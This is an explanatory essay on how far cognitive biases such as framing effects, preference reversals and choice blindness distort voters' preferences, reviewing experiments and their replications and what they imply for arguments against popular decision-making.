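# How far cognitive biases distort people's preferences and votes, and what follows for popular decision-making

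## The argument from bias, and how the size of a bias is measured

A cognitive bias is a tendency to misjudge in a predictable direction, unlike random error, which falls on both sides of the truth. Psychologists have catalogued dozens of biases since the early 1970s, when Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began to publish experiments on how people estimate probabilities and choose between risky options. By then political scientists, working mostly from opinion surveys, had found that many voters knew little about parties and policies. Both bodies of research bear on the old question of how much a population should decide for itself, either by electing its rulers or through direct democracy, in which people vote on policies in referendums and citizens' initiatives.

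Some writers conclude from this research that the public should decide less. Getting from the psychology to that conclusion takes five steps:

1. Individuals err when they form preferences and judge policies.
2. Their errors lean the same way, so adding up the votes does not cancel them.
3. The errors are large enough to change collective decisions.
4. Some other decision-maker would err less on the same questions.
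5. The gain would outweigh the cost of taking the decision from the public.

A laboratory finding that people misjudge probabilities supports the claim that individuals err, and leaves the other four claims open.

The best-known early version of the argument is a parable in Plato's *Republic*. Socrates describes a ship whose captain is bigger and stronger than the crew but is rather deaf and short-sighted and knows little about navigation. The sailors fight over the helm, though none of them has learned to steer, and they dismiss the true pilot as a star-gazer. The captain stands for the people and the sailors for politicians. John Stuart Mill, writing in 1861, wanted every adult to have a vote and the better educated to have several. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* classes Mill's scheme as a form of epistocracy, a system that gives more political power to people judged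 more knowledgeable. Among recent writers, the economist Bryan Caplan, in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), argues for leaving more to markets; the legal scholar Ilya Somin, in *Democracy and Political Ignorance*, for smaller and more local government; and the philosopher Jason Brennan, in *Against Democracy* (2016), for epistocracy. The political scientists Achen and Bartels, in *Democracy for realists* (2016), are as pessimistic about voters as any of these writers, and they criticise referendums in particular. They want stronger organisations to represent ordinary citizens and far more social and economic equality, though they admit to having "no blueprint". They do not want to hand power to the knowledgeable, who in their view often follow the party line more closely than other people do.

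In *Rethinking Citizen Competence*, Klein and Porter (2025) argue that recent research, most of it on Americans, considerably weakens the case for the usual worries about voters.

### Why the direction of the errors matters

Widespread ignorance does not by itself produce bad decisions, as Caplan explains, though he thinks voters do decide badly. In an electorate of a million where 1% of voters are well informed and the other 99% choose at random between two candidates, the random votes will split almost evenly, with a gap usually under 2,000. If the 10,000 informed voters split 7,000 to 3,000, their margin of 4,000 will decide nearly every election. Political scientists call this the miracle of aggregation. The same thing happens outside politics. Caplan gives the example of a competition in which 787 people estimated how much an ox weighed, and their average answer was within a pound of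 the truth.

The result can fail if the uninformed voters lean towards the worse candidate. Suppose the 990,000 favour that candidate by 51 to 49. The candidate then gets 504,900 of their votes and wins even if all 10,000 informed voters choose the other. Any share above about 50.5% would be enough. But if 30% of voters are informed and unanimous, the worse candidate needs more than 71% of the remaining votes to win. How large a bias must be to elect the worse candidate therefore depends on how many voters are free of it and how far those voters agree.

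Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, makes the same point in another form. If each voter is more likely than not to pick the better of two options, votes sincerely, and errs independently of the others, then the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the electorate grows. With 10,000 voters who are each right 51% of the time, that chance is about 97.7%. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives 99.97%, which is too high.) If each voter is right only 49% of the time, it falls to about 2%. Voters who listen to the same broadcasters and party leaders share mistakes, so ten thousand of them provide far less evidence about which option is better than ten thousand independent voters would.

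The psychological literature gives reason to suspect that people's errors lean in the same direction, but Caplan concedes that it does not get the argument far on its own, since people could be bad at statistics and still judge policy well. The errors that matter are those about questions voters actually face. The philosopher Thomas Christiano, reviewing Brennan's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, objects more broadly to inferring how well democracies work from the failings of individual citizens. People who know nothing about engines take their car to a mechanic, and voters likewise use voting shortcuts, easily obtained cues such as a party label or an endorsement, in place of detailed knowledge. A cue can mislead, and when many voters follow the same bad cue, their errors lean in the same direction. Surveys of what individuals know cannot show how often that happens.

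Even if voters are proven to be biased, they must still be compared with other decision-makers. Somin accepts this, writing that limits on voters' power are defensible only if there is reason to think that other arrangements might handle information problems better. Judges, ministers and economists have biases too, so an experiment that tests only ordinary citizens cannot show that someone else would do better.

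The harm in taking a decision away from voters depends on what one thinks voting is for. Klein and Porter separate three values: reliability, which is roughly whether decisions fit the facts; accountability, whether citizens can hold leaders responsible; and inclusive equality, whether citizens stand as equals. An expert panel might do better on reliability but worse on the other two. Somin answers the charge of paternalism with Mill's view that a vote is power over other people. When the majority chooses badly, those who voted the other way also suffer.

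### Ignorance, biased reasoning, unstable preferences and manipulation

Writers on voter competence often run together four failings that have different causes and call for different evidence.

Ignorance is the lack of a relevant fact. Somin cites a poll from May 2009 in which only 24% of Americans knew that the "cap and trade" bill, which the House of Representatives passed as a measure against global warming, had to do with the environment. The standard explanation for such ignorance is that one vote almost never decides an election, so an individual gains little by learning about the issues. Ignorance alone doesn't push votes in a particular direction, because people who lack a fact may guess, abstain or follow a cue, and the electorate's choice depends on which of these they do.

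Biased reasoning is the slanted handling of facts that a person has or could easily get. One form is motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome. Achen and Bartels give an example that distinguishes it from ignorance. The American budget deficit fell by more than half during Bill Clinton's first term, yet most Republicans in a 1996 survey believed that it had grown, and moderately well-informed Republicans were less accurate than the least informed. If ignorance were the only cause, a little knowledge should have made them more accurate. Caplan argues that people can hold comforting political errors with almost no harm to themselves, because their individual votes change nothing. Christiano reports that Brennan calls people who are merely ignorant "hobbits" and those who are informed but tribal "hooligans".

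Preferences are unstable when they shift with features of a question that should not matter. The clearest sign is a framing effect, a change in choice caused by describing the same options in different words. It violates description invariance, the principle that equivalent descriptions should lead to the same choice. Even a person who knows every fact in the question and reasons without partisan slant can answer differently when the wording changes. In Brookings' *Is Popular Rule Possible*, Larry Bartels draws the radical conclusion that if arbitrary changes of format can produce contradictory expressions of the popular will, there may be no meaningful public preference for a vote to measure.

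People are open to manipulation when someone else can change their choices on purpose. The political scientist James Druckman (2001) separates this from instability. He points out that worries about framing rest on two conjectures, that citizens base preferences on arbitrary information and that elites often use framing to manipulate them. Either could be true without the other. People's answers may shift without anyone trying to influence them, and a public that is easily influenced may hear from rival campaigns that push in opposite directions. Chong and Druckman tested the effect of such competition in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, with experiments on urban growth and an extremist group's right to rally. They found that competition changes the influence of framing but does not eliminate it.

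### An answer that varies and an answer that is mistaken

Suppose researchers split a large sample at random and ask each half about the same policy, using different but equivalent wordings. In the first half 60% support the policy, and in the second 45% do. Leaving sampling error aside, the wording must have decided the answer for at least 15% of people. The true share could be higher, because some people may have been swayed in the opposite direction, which would hide part of the effect. But the experiment does not show which wording produced the better answers, or whether anyone was wrong. Some respondents may have had no settled view, and others may have reasonably taken the wording as a hint about what the questioner recommends.

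A mistaken answer, by contrast, can be stable, and identifying it as mistaken requires a standard to compare it with. Caplan discusses several standards in an essay for Cato Unbound, *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2006). The simplest is known facts. In one survey, 41% of Americans named foreign aid as one of the two biggest areas of the federal budget, and only 14% named Social Security, the public pension programme. Foreign aid actually takes around 1% of the budget and Social Security about a fifth.

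When the correct answer can't simply be looked up, researchers can compare the public with experts, adjusting for income and other traits that might slant the experts' views. Caplan grants that experts have been wrong before. Another method compares well-informed citizens with less informed citizens who are otherwise similar. This gives an estimate of the information effect, the gap between people's actual opinions and those they would hold if better informed. The estimate is only as good as the matching, since people who follow politics differ from the rest in ways that surveys may miss. None of these comparisons can settle a pure question of value, such as how much growth to give up for a cleaner river.

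In the five-step argument, variation undermines the claim that a vote reveals what people want. But it offers little support for the claim that somebody else would err less, because it does not show which decision would be better.

### Percentage points, d and the reliability of an estimate

Researchers report effects on yes-or-no answers in percentage points, the unit of difference between two percentages. A rise from 50% to 52% is a rise of two percentage points, or 4%. In a two-way contest, the other side loses two points, so the margin changes by four points.

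Many experiments collect ratings instead, and researchers report the effect size d. This is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread. If ratings on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5 and the average moves from 4.0 to 4.3, d is 0.2. The statistician Jacob Cohen proposed calling 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. At 0.2 the two groups' ratings overlap almost completely, and a random person from the higher-scoring group will have a higher rating than a random person from the other group about 56% of the time.

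Comparing ratings with votes means turning d into percentage points. The usual conversion supposes that each person has an underlying leaning, that leanings follow a bell-shaped curve known as the logistic, and that a person says yes once the leaning passes some threshold. The formula, which appears in R Documentation's *d_to_r {effectsize}*, a manual page for statistical software, is

log(OR) = d × π / √3

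Here log is the natural logarithm and OR is the odds ratio: the odds of a yes in one group divided by the odds in the other, where the odds are the share saying yes divided by the share saying no. The factor π/√3, about 1.81, is the standard deviation of the logistic curve. For d = 0.2, log(OR) is 0.363 and OR is 1.44. A baseline of 50% means odds of 1, so the new odds are 1.44, and 1.44 / 2.44 is 59%. An effect that psychologists label small has moved a yes-or-no choice by nine points. From a lopsided baseline the same d moves fewer people:

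| d | Share saying yes, from a baseline of 50% | Share saying yes, from a baseline of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50.9% | 10.3% |
| 0.05 | 52.3% | 10.8% |
| 0.2 | 59.0% | 13.8% |
| 0.5 | 71.2% | 21.6% |
| 0.8 | 81.0% | 32.2% |

Any such figure is an estimate from a sample. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples. Suppose an experiment finds 50% in one group and 59% in the other. With 100 people per group, the interval for the difference runs from about −5 to +23 points, which is compatible with either no effect or a very large one. With 1,000 per group, it runs from about 5 to 13 points.

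Small samples do the most harm when combined with publication bias, the tendency for studies with positive results to be published more often than others. Suppose a true effect is two points and many teams each test it on 100 people per group. With groups that size, a measured gap must reach about 14 points to be statistically significant. If journals print only significant results in the expected direction, every published estimate will be at least seven times the true effect, even if no one cheated.

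The main defence is preregistration, in which researchers lodge a public, dated record of their hypothesis, sample size and planned analysis before they see the data. Preregistration doesn't fix a badly designed experiment, but it makes it harder for researchers to try several analyses and report only the one that worked, and it lets other people see which studies were never published.

### From one answer to an election

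A framing effect of nine points in an experiment may move an election by much less. In the experiment, everyone reads the message, answers a minute later and hears no reply from the other side. Suppose a real campaign's wording reaches a fifth of voters, half the effect fades by polling day, and the rival side's wording cancels half of what remains. The effect on the election would then be 0.45 points. These fractions are invented, but researchers can measure the real ones, which a laboratory result alone does not provide. A large effect on individual voters can also disappear from the total if it pushes them in opposite directions.

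A weak influence can change the result of a close vote if it reaches everybody at the moment of choice and pushes them all the same way, as the layout of a ballot paper might. A d of 0.05 is very small by psychologists' standards, but in an evenly balanced contest it shifts the vote by 2.3 percentage points, enough to reverse a 52–48 result.

A very small influence can decide a very close election. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly six million. He would have lost if about 270 of his voters had switched to his opponent. On the conversion above, that corresponds to a d of roughly 0.0001, far too small for any experiment to detect. Every influence that moved Florida's voters towards Bush by that much was decisive, including many that nobody would call a bias. The fact that a bias changed the result of one election is therefore weak evidence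 that the bias is large. It is better to judge its size by how many elections it could change. A bias that adds two percentage points to a candidate's vote share can change the result only where the winner's margin is under four points.

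## Experiments that change the wording of a choice

The best-known evidence that preferences depend on wording comes from a question about an epidemic. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual Asian disease that would otherwise kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group of 152 read that programme A would save 200 people, while programme B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group of 155 read that 400 people would die under programme C, while under programme D there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would.

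Saving 200 people out of 600 leaves 400 dead, so A and C are the same programme, and so are B and D. Yet 72% of the first group chose the certain option, against 22% of the second. Both programmes save 200 people on average, so a reasonable person may prefer either the certainty or the gamble. But under description invariance, that preference should not depend on the wording.

Tversky and Kahneman explain the result with prospect theory, their account of how people value uncertain outcomes. It holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each additional life counts for slightly less than the one before. The word "saved" puts the reference point at 600 deaths, so every outcome looks like a gain. The word "die" puts it at no deaths, so every outcome looks like a loss. Suppose the felt value of x lives is x^0.88, using the exponent Tversky and Kahneman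 estimated for money in 1992. Then saving 200 people for certain is worth 200^0.88, or about 106, and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth about 93, so the theory predicts that people should prefer the certain option. With deaths, the certain loss of 400 people is worth about −195 and a two-thirds chance of losing 600 is worth about −186, so people should prefer the gamble.

### How many people would contradict themselves

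Nobody in the experiment answered both versions, so the results only set limits on how many people would answer inconsistently. People fall into four groups according to what they would choose under each wording, and the group sizes must fit the observed 72% and 22%. The table shows the two extreme cases.

| Choice under "saved" | Choice under "die" | Fewest inconsistent people | Most inconsistent people |
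|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | Certain | 22% | 0% |
| Certain | Gamble | 50% | 72% |
| Gamble | Certain | 0% | 22% |
| Gamble | Gamble | 28% | 6% |

Between 50% and 94% of people would therefore answer differently under the two wordings, leaving aside a sampling error of about ten points either way. Some of that inconsistency may not come from the wording, since people who answer at random would contradict themselves half the time even if they read the same version twice.

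*Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making* (2018) reports a much weaker effect. Of 316 participants, 58% made the choice the wording favoured, compared with the 50% expected by chance. These people did not differ reliably from the others on measures of thinking style. If that holds generally, handing decisions to more reflective people would do little to remove the effect. Tversky and Kahneman also found the reversal among university faculty and physicians. A later section covers framing among politicians and officials.

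Another problem in the 1981 paper, unlike the disease problem, has a right answer. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two decisions to make together. One was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000. The other was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people (73%) chose the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the opposite pair, which gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, and so is better however the gamble turns out. When another 86 people saw the two combined gambles side by side, all of them picked the better one. In a version with small real stakes, 60% still took the worse combination. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that people often judge related decisions separately in ordinary life too, and would often reverse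 their preferences if they considered the decisions together.

### Repeating the disease problem

The effect has been replicated, at about half its original size. *Investigating variation in replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) reports the Many Labs project, which ran the same short set of experiments on 36 samples totalling more than 6,000 people. The disease problem gave a d of 0.60 (99% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.67), compared with 1.13 in the original study. The gap between the two wordings was about 28 percentage points, compared with 50 originally. The effect was statistically significant in the expected direction in 86% of the samples and in the opposite direction in none. It barely differed between laboratory and online samples, or between Americans and others.

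Publication bias cannot explain this result, because the project reported every sample. A meta-analysis of framing studies by Steiger and Kühberger (2018), which corrected for publication bias, gave a similar d of 0.52.

Rachev, Han and colleagues (2021) put the question to 88,181 people in 47 countries between March and May 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic had made it less hypothetical. *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic* reports a d of 0.69, slightly more than in Many Labs. The participants were volunteers recruited through social media, and nearly three-quarters were women, so the figure does not describe any country's population. The effect was somewhat larger among people who were more worried about the virus.

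Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, asked 1,000 respondents to an American election survey in September and October 2020 to imagine being in charge of pandemic policy in their own state, where ending all restrictions would cause 600 deaths a week. The share choosing the certain option differed by only about five points between the "saved" and "deaths" wordings, which was not statistically significant. With about a third of the sample reading each version, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −3 to +13 points, which rules out an effect as large as the one in Many Labs.

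Gaines found a gap of about 20 points among people who knew someone who had died of COVID-19, compared with six among those who did not, though the first group was too small for the result to be reliable. If the difference is real, it counts against the possibility that months of argument about real restrictions had weakened the effect by making people think harder about the choice. Gaines had also changed the "saved" wording so that the first option would save 200 "of those 600 people", which makes the arithmetic easier to see. That may have weakened the effect, although the answers that departed most from the 1981 results came from the "deaths" version. The study's small effect is an exception. Most of the 11 other estimates from 2020 that Gaines compares it with are at least as large as the Many Labs figure, though none reaches the original 50 points.

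Another doubt is that the effect may come from incomplete descriptions of the options. The certain option, "200 people will be saved", leaves out the 400 who will not be, whereas the gamble mentions both its good and its bad outcome. People who read the "saved" version therefore compare a purely good description with a mixed one, and people who read the "die" version compare a purely bad description with a mixed one. In *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly (but Only Partly) From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, DeKay and Dou tested 18 versions in which each option mentioned its good side, its bad side or both, using choices about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. Pairing different versions enlarged, removed or reversed the usual effect. When both wordings described both options completely, an effect about half the standard size remained.

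That remaining effect was a surprise because earlier experiments had usually found none when the descriptions were complete. The first evidence for it came from 97 people. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete*, repeated the test on a sample of 1,697 people that resembled the American population, and found the effect again among the 477 who read complete descriptions of both options. Spelling out the missing outcomes thus removes a good part of the bias but not all of it.

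Even a robust effect on this question may predict little of what people do. Rachev and colleagues asked participants how far they had done everything they could to reduce the spread of the virus, and the size of the framing effect was unrelated to their answers. Meta-analyses by O'Keefe and Jensen (2008, 2009) likewise found that stressing the gains from acting, rather than the losses from failing to act, made very little difference in persuasive messages (a d of about 0.1).

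### Choosing a bet and putting a price on it

Preferences can also change with the kind of answer a researcher asks for. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed this in 1971 with pairs of bets like these:

- The safer bet gives a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1.
- The long shot gives an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50.

A safer bet and a long shot pay almost the same on average, $3.86 and $3.85. Many people say they would rather play the safer bet, but when they own each bet in turn and name the lowest price at which they would sell it, they ask more for the long shot. Economists call this a preference reversal. If prices and choices both expressed one underlying preference, people would choose the bet they priced higher.

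In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, 127 of 173 students put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safer bet. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that this result came from careless answers to hypothetical questions, and in 1979 they repeated the experiment with real money. People who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the long shot 56% of the time without real stakes and 70% of the time with them. The opposite reversal, choosing the long shot but pricing the safer bet higher, occurred only 11% of the time without real stakes and 13% with them. Random carelessness could not easily explain why one reversal was so much more common than the other.

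The usual explanation is that people asked to name a price start from the largest sum in view, the $16 prize, and adjust too little for the low chance of winning. Tversky and Kahneman mention this tendency, known as anchoring, as a reason to distrust prices as a measure of preference.

Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic found a similar reversal on a question of public spending in 1988. They described two road-safety programmes for a country where about 600 people a year died in traffic accidents. One would cut the number to 500 at a cost of $55 million, and the other would cut it to 570 at a cost of $12 million. About two-thirds of the participants who were asked to choose between them chose the more expensive one. Other participants saw the same figures with the $55 million left blank, and filled in the cost that would make the two programmes equally attractive. More than 90% wrote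 a sum smaller than $55 million, which implies that they would prefer the cheaper programme at the actual price. Voters in a referendum choose between options, while economists who value a park or a cleaner river often ask people what they would pay. The same public could rank the same policies differently under the two methods, and neither ranking is obviously the true one.

### Questions about public policy

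The wording of a survey question can determine whether a policy gets majority support. In an experiment that Donald Rugg published in 1941, 62% of Americans said "no" when asked whether the United States should allow speeches against democracy, but only 46% said "yes" when asked whether it should forbid them. Not allowing such speeches means forbidding them, so both answers support the same policy, but only the first wording produced a majority for it. Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment in Many Labs and found the effect again. After they corrected an error in their analysis in 2019, the effect size (d) was 0.76, larger than in Rugg's experiment.

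Many Labs also repeated an experiment from around 1950 on the order of questions. In the original, Americans were more willing to let communist reporters work in the United States if they had first answered a question about American reporters working in communist countries. The replication, which usually used North Korea as the communist country, found an effect of d = 0.30, which would raise support from 50% to about 63%.

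Gelman, Bullock and Sood (2026), in *Big if true*, cite a survey experiment in which support for letting gay men and women serve in the American armed forces was ten points higher when the question used "gay" instead of "homosexual". A much larger gap appeared in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American opinion. In the mid-1980s, 20% to 25% of respondents said the country spent too little on "welfare", but 63% to 65% said it spent too little on "assistance to the poor".

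Not all of these pairs are strictly equivalent. "Welfare" referred to particular programmes with their own reputation, and someone could dislike those programmes and still want the government to help the poor. The gap in support still matters to a politician reading the polls, but it is weaker evidence of inconsistency than the gap between "allow" and "forbid". Much of what political scientists call framing changes more than the wording. An experimenter who presents an extremist group's rally to some people as a matter of free speech and to others as a matter of public safety gives them different reasons to consider. People who change their minds in response to those reasons do not violate description invariance.

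Tversky and Kahneman describe a debate over whether shops could charge more to customers who paid by credit card. The credit card industry's representatives wanted the price difference called a cash discount rather than a credit card surcharge. Customers pay the same either way, but they resist a surcharge more strongly than they resist giving up a discount. How a risk is divided up also affects people's judgments. In an unpublished study that Tversky and Kahneman cite, people thought less of a vaccine that worked in half of all cases than of one that gave complete protection against one of two equally likely strains, though both cut the chance of illness from 20% to 10%.

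Gelman and colleagues distinguish findings like these from a stronger claim, that stimuli unrelated to the subject can change people's politics. A person who reacts to "homosexual" is responding to the tone of the question, since the word was often pejorative at the time. A picture of the American flag in the corner of a screen has no such bearing on a question about tax or abortion. One team reported in 2011 that a flag made people's political views more conservative, with an effect size (d) of 0.50. Klein and colleagues found a d of 0.03 in American samples totalling nearly 4,900 people, which is indistinguishable from zero. Evidence that voters respond to the wording of a question does not show that they also respond to irrelevant stimuli.

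### Hearing both versions and talking them over

In most wording experiments, people see only one description of the options, which seldom happens in politics. Druckman repeated the disease problem in 2001 with a third group, who read both the number saved and the number who would die. Their choices fell between those of the other two groups, close to an even split. The wording also mattered less when he presented the options as the programmes of the two main American parties, because people could use the party labels to choose.

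In a larger study published in 2004, Druckman gave some participants a rival description of the problem after the first and had others discuss it in small groups. The wording effect largely disappeared among people who read the rival description and among those whose group included people who had read the other version. Discussion among people who had all read the same version reduced the effect less. Druckman and Kjersten Nelson had found a similar pattern in 2003 using newspaper-style articles on campaign finance, which presented reform as a question of either free speech or special interests. Conversation removed the articles' influence only in groups whose members had read different articles.

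Later evidence is less clear-cut. In Gaines's study, people who read about both lives saved and deaths were slightly more likely to choose the certain option than people who read only about lives saved, and clearly more likely than people who read only about deaths. If the two descriptions simply cancelled each other out, the result should have fallen between those of the other two groups. Similarly, in Chong and Druckman's experiments on competing political messages, competition changed the influence of framing without eliminating it. In DeKay's large sample, the effect persisted even with complete descriptions, which suggests that supplying the missing facts does not remove it for everybody.

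Still, the 28-point gap from Many Labs is a poor guide to a campaign in which people hear rival descriptions. The effect could come closer to that figure on an obscure issue that only one side discusses. A referendum mixes the two situations, because voters may hear several descriptions during the campaign but read only one on the ballot paper. A later section covers how much the ballot wording matters.

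### When the wording is a clue

There is also a case that many people who respond to wording are reasoning well. The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argue that a speaker's choice between logically equivalent descriptions can give the listener evidence. People tend to call a glass half empty if it was full before and half full if it was empty, so a listener who hears "half empty" can reasonably infer that the glass was probably full before. Likewise, someone who describes a medical programme by the lives it saves may be hinting that it does better than expected, or that they recommend it.

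David Mandel offers a more specific explanation of the disease problem. In everyday speech, "200 people will be saved" often means that at least 200 will be. On that reading, the certain programme is better than the gamble, which saves 200 on average. If "400 people will die" means at least 400, the certain programme is worse than the gamble. People who read the numbers this way are therefore choosing sensibly if they pick the certain programme in the first version and the gamble in the second. In two experiments Mandel published in 2014, the effect vanished when the wording included "exactly". In a third, most people reported reading the ordinary wording as "at least".

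This explanation probably accounts for part of the classic effect, but it has trouble explaining DeKay's results. When a description says that 200 of the 600 people will be saved and 400 will not, "200" cannot mean "at least 200", yet about half the effect remained. Sher and McKenzie's broader argument could explain some of the rest, since a speaker who talks of people being saved may still seem to favour the programme even after listing the deaths.

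The idea fits several of the survey results too. "Forbid" sounds harsher than "not allow", and a question about American reporters abroad reminds people of the principle of equal treatment, which they may not have considered. The idea explains the preference reversals less well. Lichtenstein and Slovic's participants saw the same bets both times, with every probability stated, so it is hard to see what they could have learned about the bets from being asked for a price. Nor does the idea justify the choices of people who risked losing $760 when they could have risked $750 for a bigger prize. Nobody chose the worse combination in a separate group that saw the sums added up.

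Tversky and Kahneman observe that people generally want their preferences not to depend on how the disease problem is described, but when they see that their answers conflict, they often do not know which to keep. Even a reasonable inference from someone's choice of words can mislead a voter, because the person choosing the words in a campaign usually wants something from the listener. In an experiment, the wording is assigned at random and is not a recommendation.

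## Experiments that test whether people know their own attitudes and future feelings

Researchers at Lund University in Sweden secretly alter people's answers to see whether those people notice. They call the failure to notice "choice blindness". In their first experiment, in 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of women, asked which face was more attractive, and then used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected. Participants objected in only 13% of these trials. In most of the others, they accepted the photograph and explained why they had preferred it.

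If people are just as unsure about their political views, then polls and votes are weaker evidence of what they want than they seem.

### An altered questionnaire during an election

Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, tried the trick on political views in the last stretch of Sweden's 2010 general election campaign, when a left-wing coalition faced a right-wing one. They recruited people in the cities of Malmö and Lund who intended to vote and had not yet done so. They altered the answers of 113 participants and left those of another 47 alone. The procedure had five steps:

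1. The participant marked a voting intention on a 100 mm line, from certain support for the left to certain support for the right, and rated 12 statements on which the coalitions disagreed, such as whether petrol taxes should rise.
2. The experimenter secretly filled in a second set of answers favouring the other coalition and, under cover of a notebook, stuck it over the first. This changed 6.8 answers on average, by about 36 mm each.
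3. The experimenter asked for the reasons behind some of the answers, including about four of the altered ones. Participants could correct any answer that looked wrong.
4. The two of them laid a colour-coded template over the sheet and counted how many answers favoured each coalition.
5. The participant commented on the total and marked a voting intention again.

Participants corrected only 22% of the altered answers they had to explain, and 47% of participants corrected none. Those who made corrections said they must have misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale. Only one person suspected a trick. 92% of participants accepted a total that contradicted their original position. The 92% figure adds little to the 22% figure, because the total was simply the sum of the answers, including the altered ones left uncorrected, as Hall and colleagues acknowledge.

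The second voting question is more informative. Voting intentions moved an average of 15.9 mm towards the false total, compared with 1.7 mm towards the true total in the group with unaltered answers. The effect size (d) was about 0.66.

Hall and colleagues conclude that up to 48% of participants were open to changing coalition, whereas polls at the time put the share of undecided voters at about 10%. Their 48% combines four groups, whose rounded shares add up to 47%:

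| First voting intention | Second voting intention | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| One coalition | The other coalition | 10% |
| One coalition | Undecided | 19% |
| Undecided | One coalition | 6% |
| Undecided | Undecided | 12% |

"Open to" changing therefore means having switched sides or been undecided at least once. About 18% of participants were undecided before the trick, so this sample, with an average age of 30, was already less settled than the electorate in the polls. After the trick, 29% of all participants moved away from the side they had started with, or about a third of those who had started with one. Only about 11 people switched from one coalition to the other.

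Nobody measured how the participants voted. The researchers revealed the trick at the end of each session, so participants had no reason to keep believing the false total until election day. About half of those whose voting intention didn't change gave their ideology or past votes as a reason.

The effect on voting intentions may not be general either. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) altered participants' political answers in Argentina, in person and online, and found no change in voting intentions.

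### Attitude change a week later

A shift that appears minutes after a trick could be momentary confusion, so Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues waited a week before telling participants about the trick in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018). They ran the experiment twice, with 140 and then 232 participants, whose average age was about 23. Each participant rated 12 policy statements on a tablet, such as whether the state should take schools back from local authorities. Participants then went over four of their answers with an experimenter, but the tablet had moved two of the four to the opposite side of the scale. Half the participants only read out their positions, while the other half also gave reasons. Everyone rated the statements again a few minutes later and once more after a week.

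People accepted about half of the altered answers in both experiments. Where they did, their own later ratings moved towards the false answer. Pooling the two experiments gives these average shifts on the 100-point scale:

| | After a few minutes | After about a week |
|---|---|---|
| Read out the false answer | 20 points | 10 points |
| Also gave reasons for it | 30 points | 20 points |

A week later, 41% of the altered answers that participants had accepted in the first experiment, and 47% in the second, were still on the opposite side from the original. Among unaltered answers, 12% and 17% had switched sides.

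These numbers overstate the trick's effect on a typical answer, because people were more likely to accept an alteration if their original view was weak, and a weak view can easily cross the midpoint. It is fairer to compare all altered answers, accepted or not, with the unaltered ones, because the answers the tablet altered were picked at random. After a week the altered answers had moved about 5 points further than the others in the first experiment and about 7 points further in the second. That is still a real change, given that nobody had argued with the participants or shown them new facts about the policies.

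Giving reasons increased the shift, but people who talked for longer did not shift more. Strandberg and colleagues suggest that people learn about their own attitudes partly by observing what they say and do. On this account, a participant has two pieces of evidence, a memory of the original answer and a record that contradicts it. Someone who trusts both equally should end up about halfway between them, which is roughly where the ratings stood a few minutes later. Strandberg and colleagues reject the idea that the results reveal a basic irrationality, since the participants drew a sensible conclusion from faked evidence.

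### What predicts correction

*Correction of Manipulated Responses in the Choice Blindness Paradigm* (2019) examined which people and which answers resist the trick. The study altered three political answers from each of 118 people, who corrected 58.4% of the alterations. Twenty-seven people corrected all three and 15 corrected none. The closer an original answer was to either end of the scale, the more likely the person was to correct the alteration. No other measure reliably improved the prediction, including how important people thought the issue was, how sure they were of their view, how interested they were in politics and how much they enjoyed hard thinking. With so few participants, the study could have missed moderate effects.

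In the larger of the two 2018 experiments, participants answered three short puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer, and each correct solution raised the odds of correcting an alteration by about half. Political involvement again made no difference, and the Swedish election study had also found no link with engagement or certainty. In the United States, *Depolarizing American voters* (2020) reports that supporters of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump corrected altered ratings of the two candidates at similar rates. These results give little reason to think that politically active citizens are better at recognising their own answers.

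The share of alterations that people correct varies widely from one study to another:

| Study | How people saw the altered answers | Share corrected |
|---|---|---|
| *Depolarizing American voters*, first experiment | On paper, in the street | 12% |
| Hall and colleagues | On paper, with an experimenter | 22% |
| *Depolarizing American voters*, second experiment | Online | 41% |
| Strandberg and colleagues | On a tablet, with an experimenter | 48% and 50% |
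| *Correction of Manipulated Responses in the Choice Blindness Paradigm* | On a tablet, with an experimenter | 58% |

People made more corrections on screens than on paper. Strandberg (2020), in *The malleability of political attitudes*, suggests this is probably because people are used to software errors but don't expect marks on paper to change. The online participants also had more detailed instructions to check their ratings, and they revised them silently instead of defending them aloud to a stranger. Because the studies differ in several ways at once, comparing them cannot show how much each difference matters.

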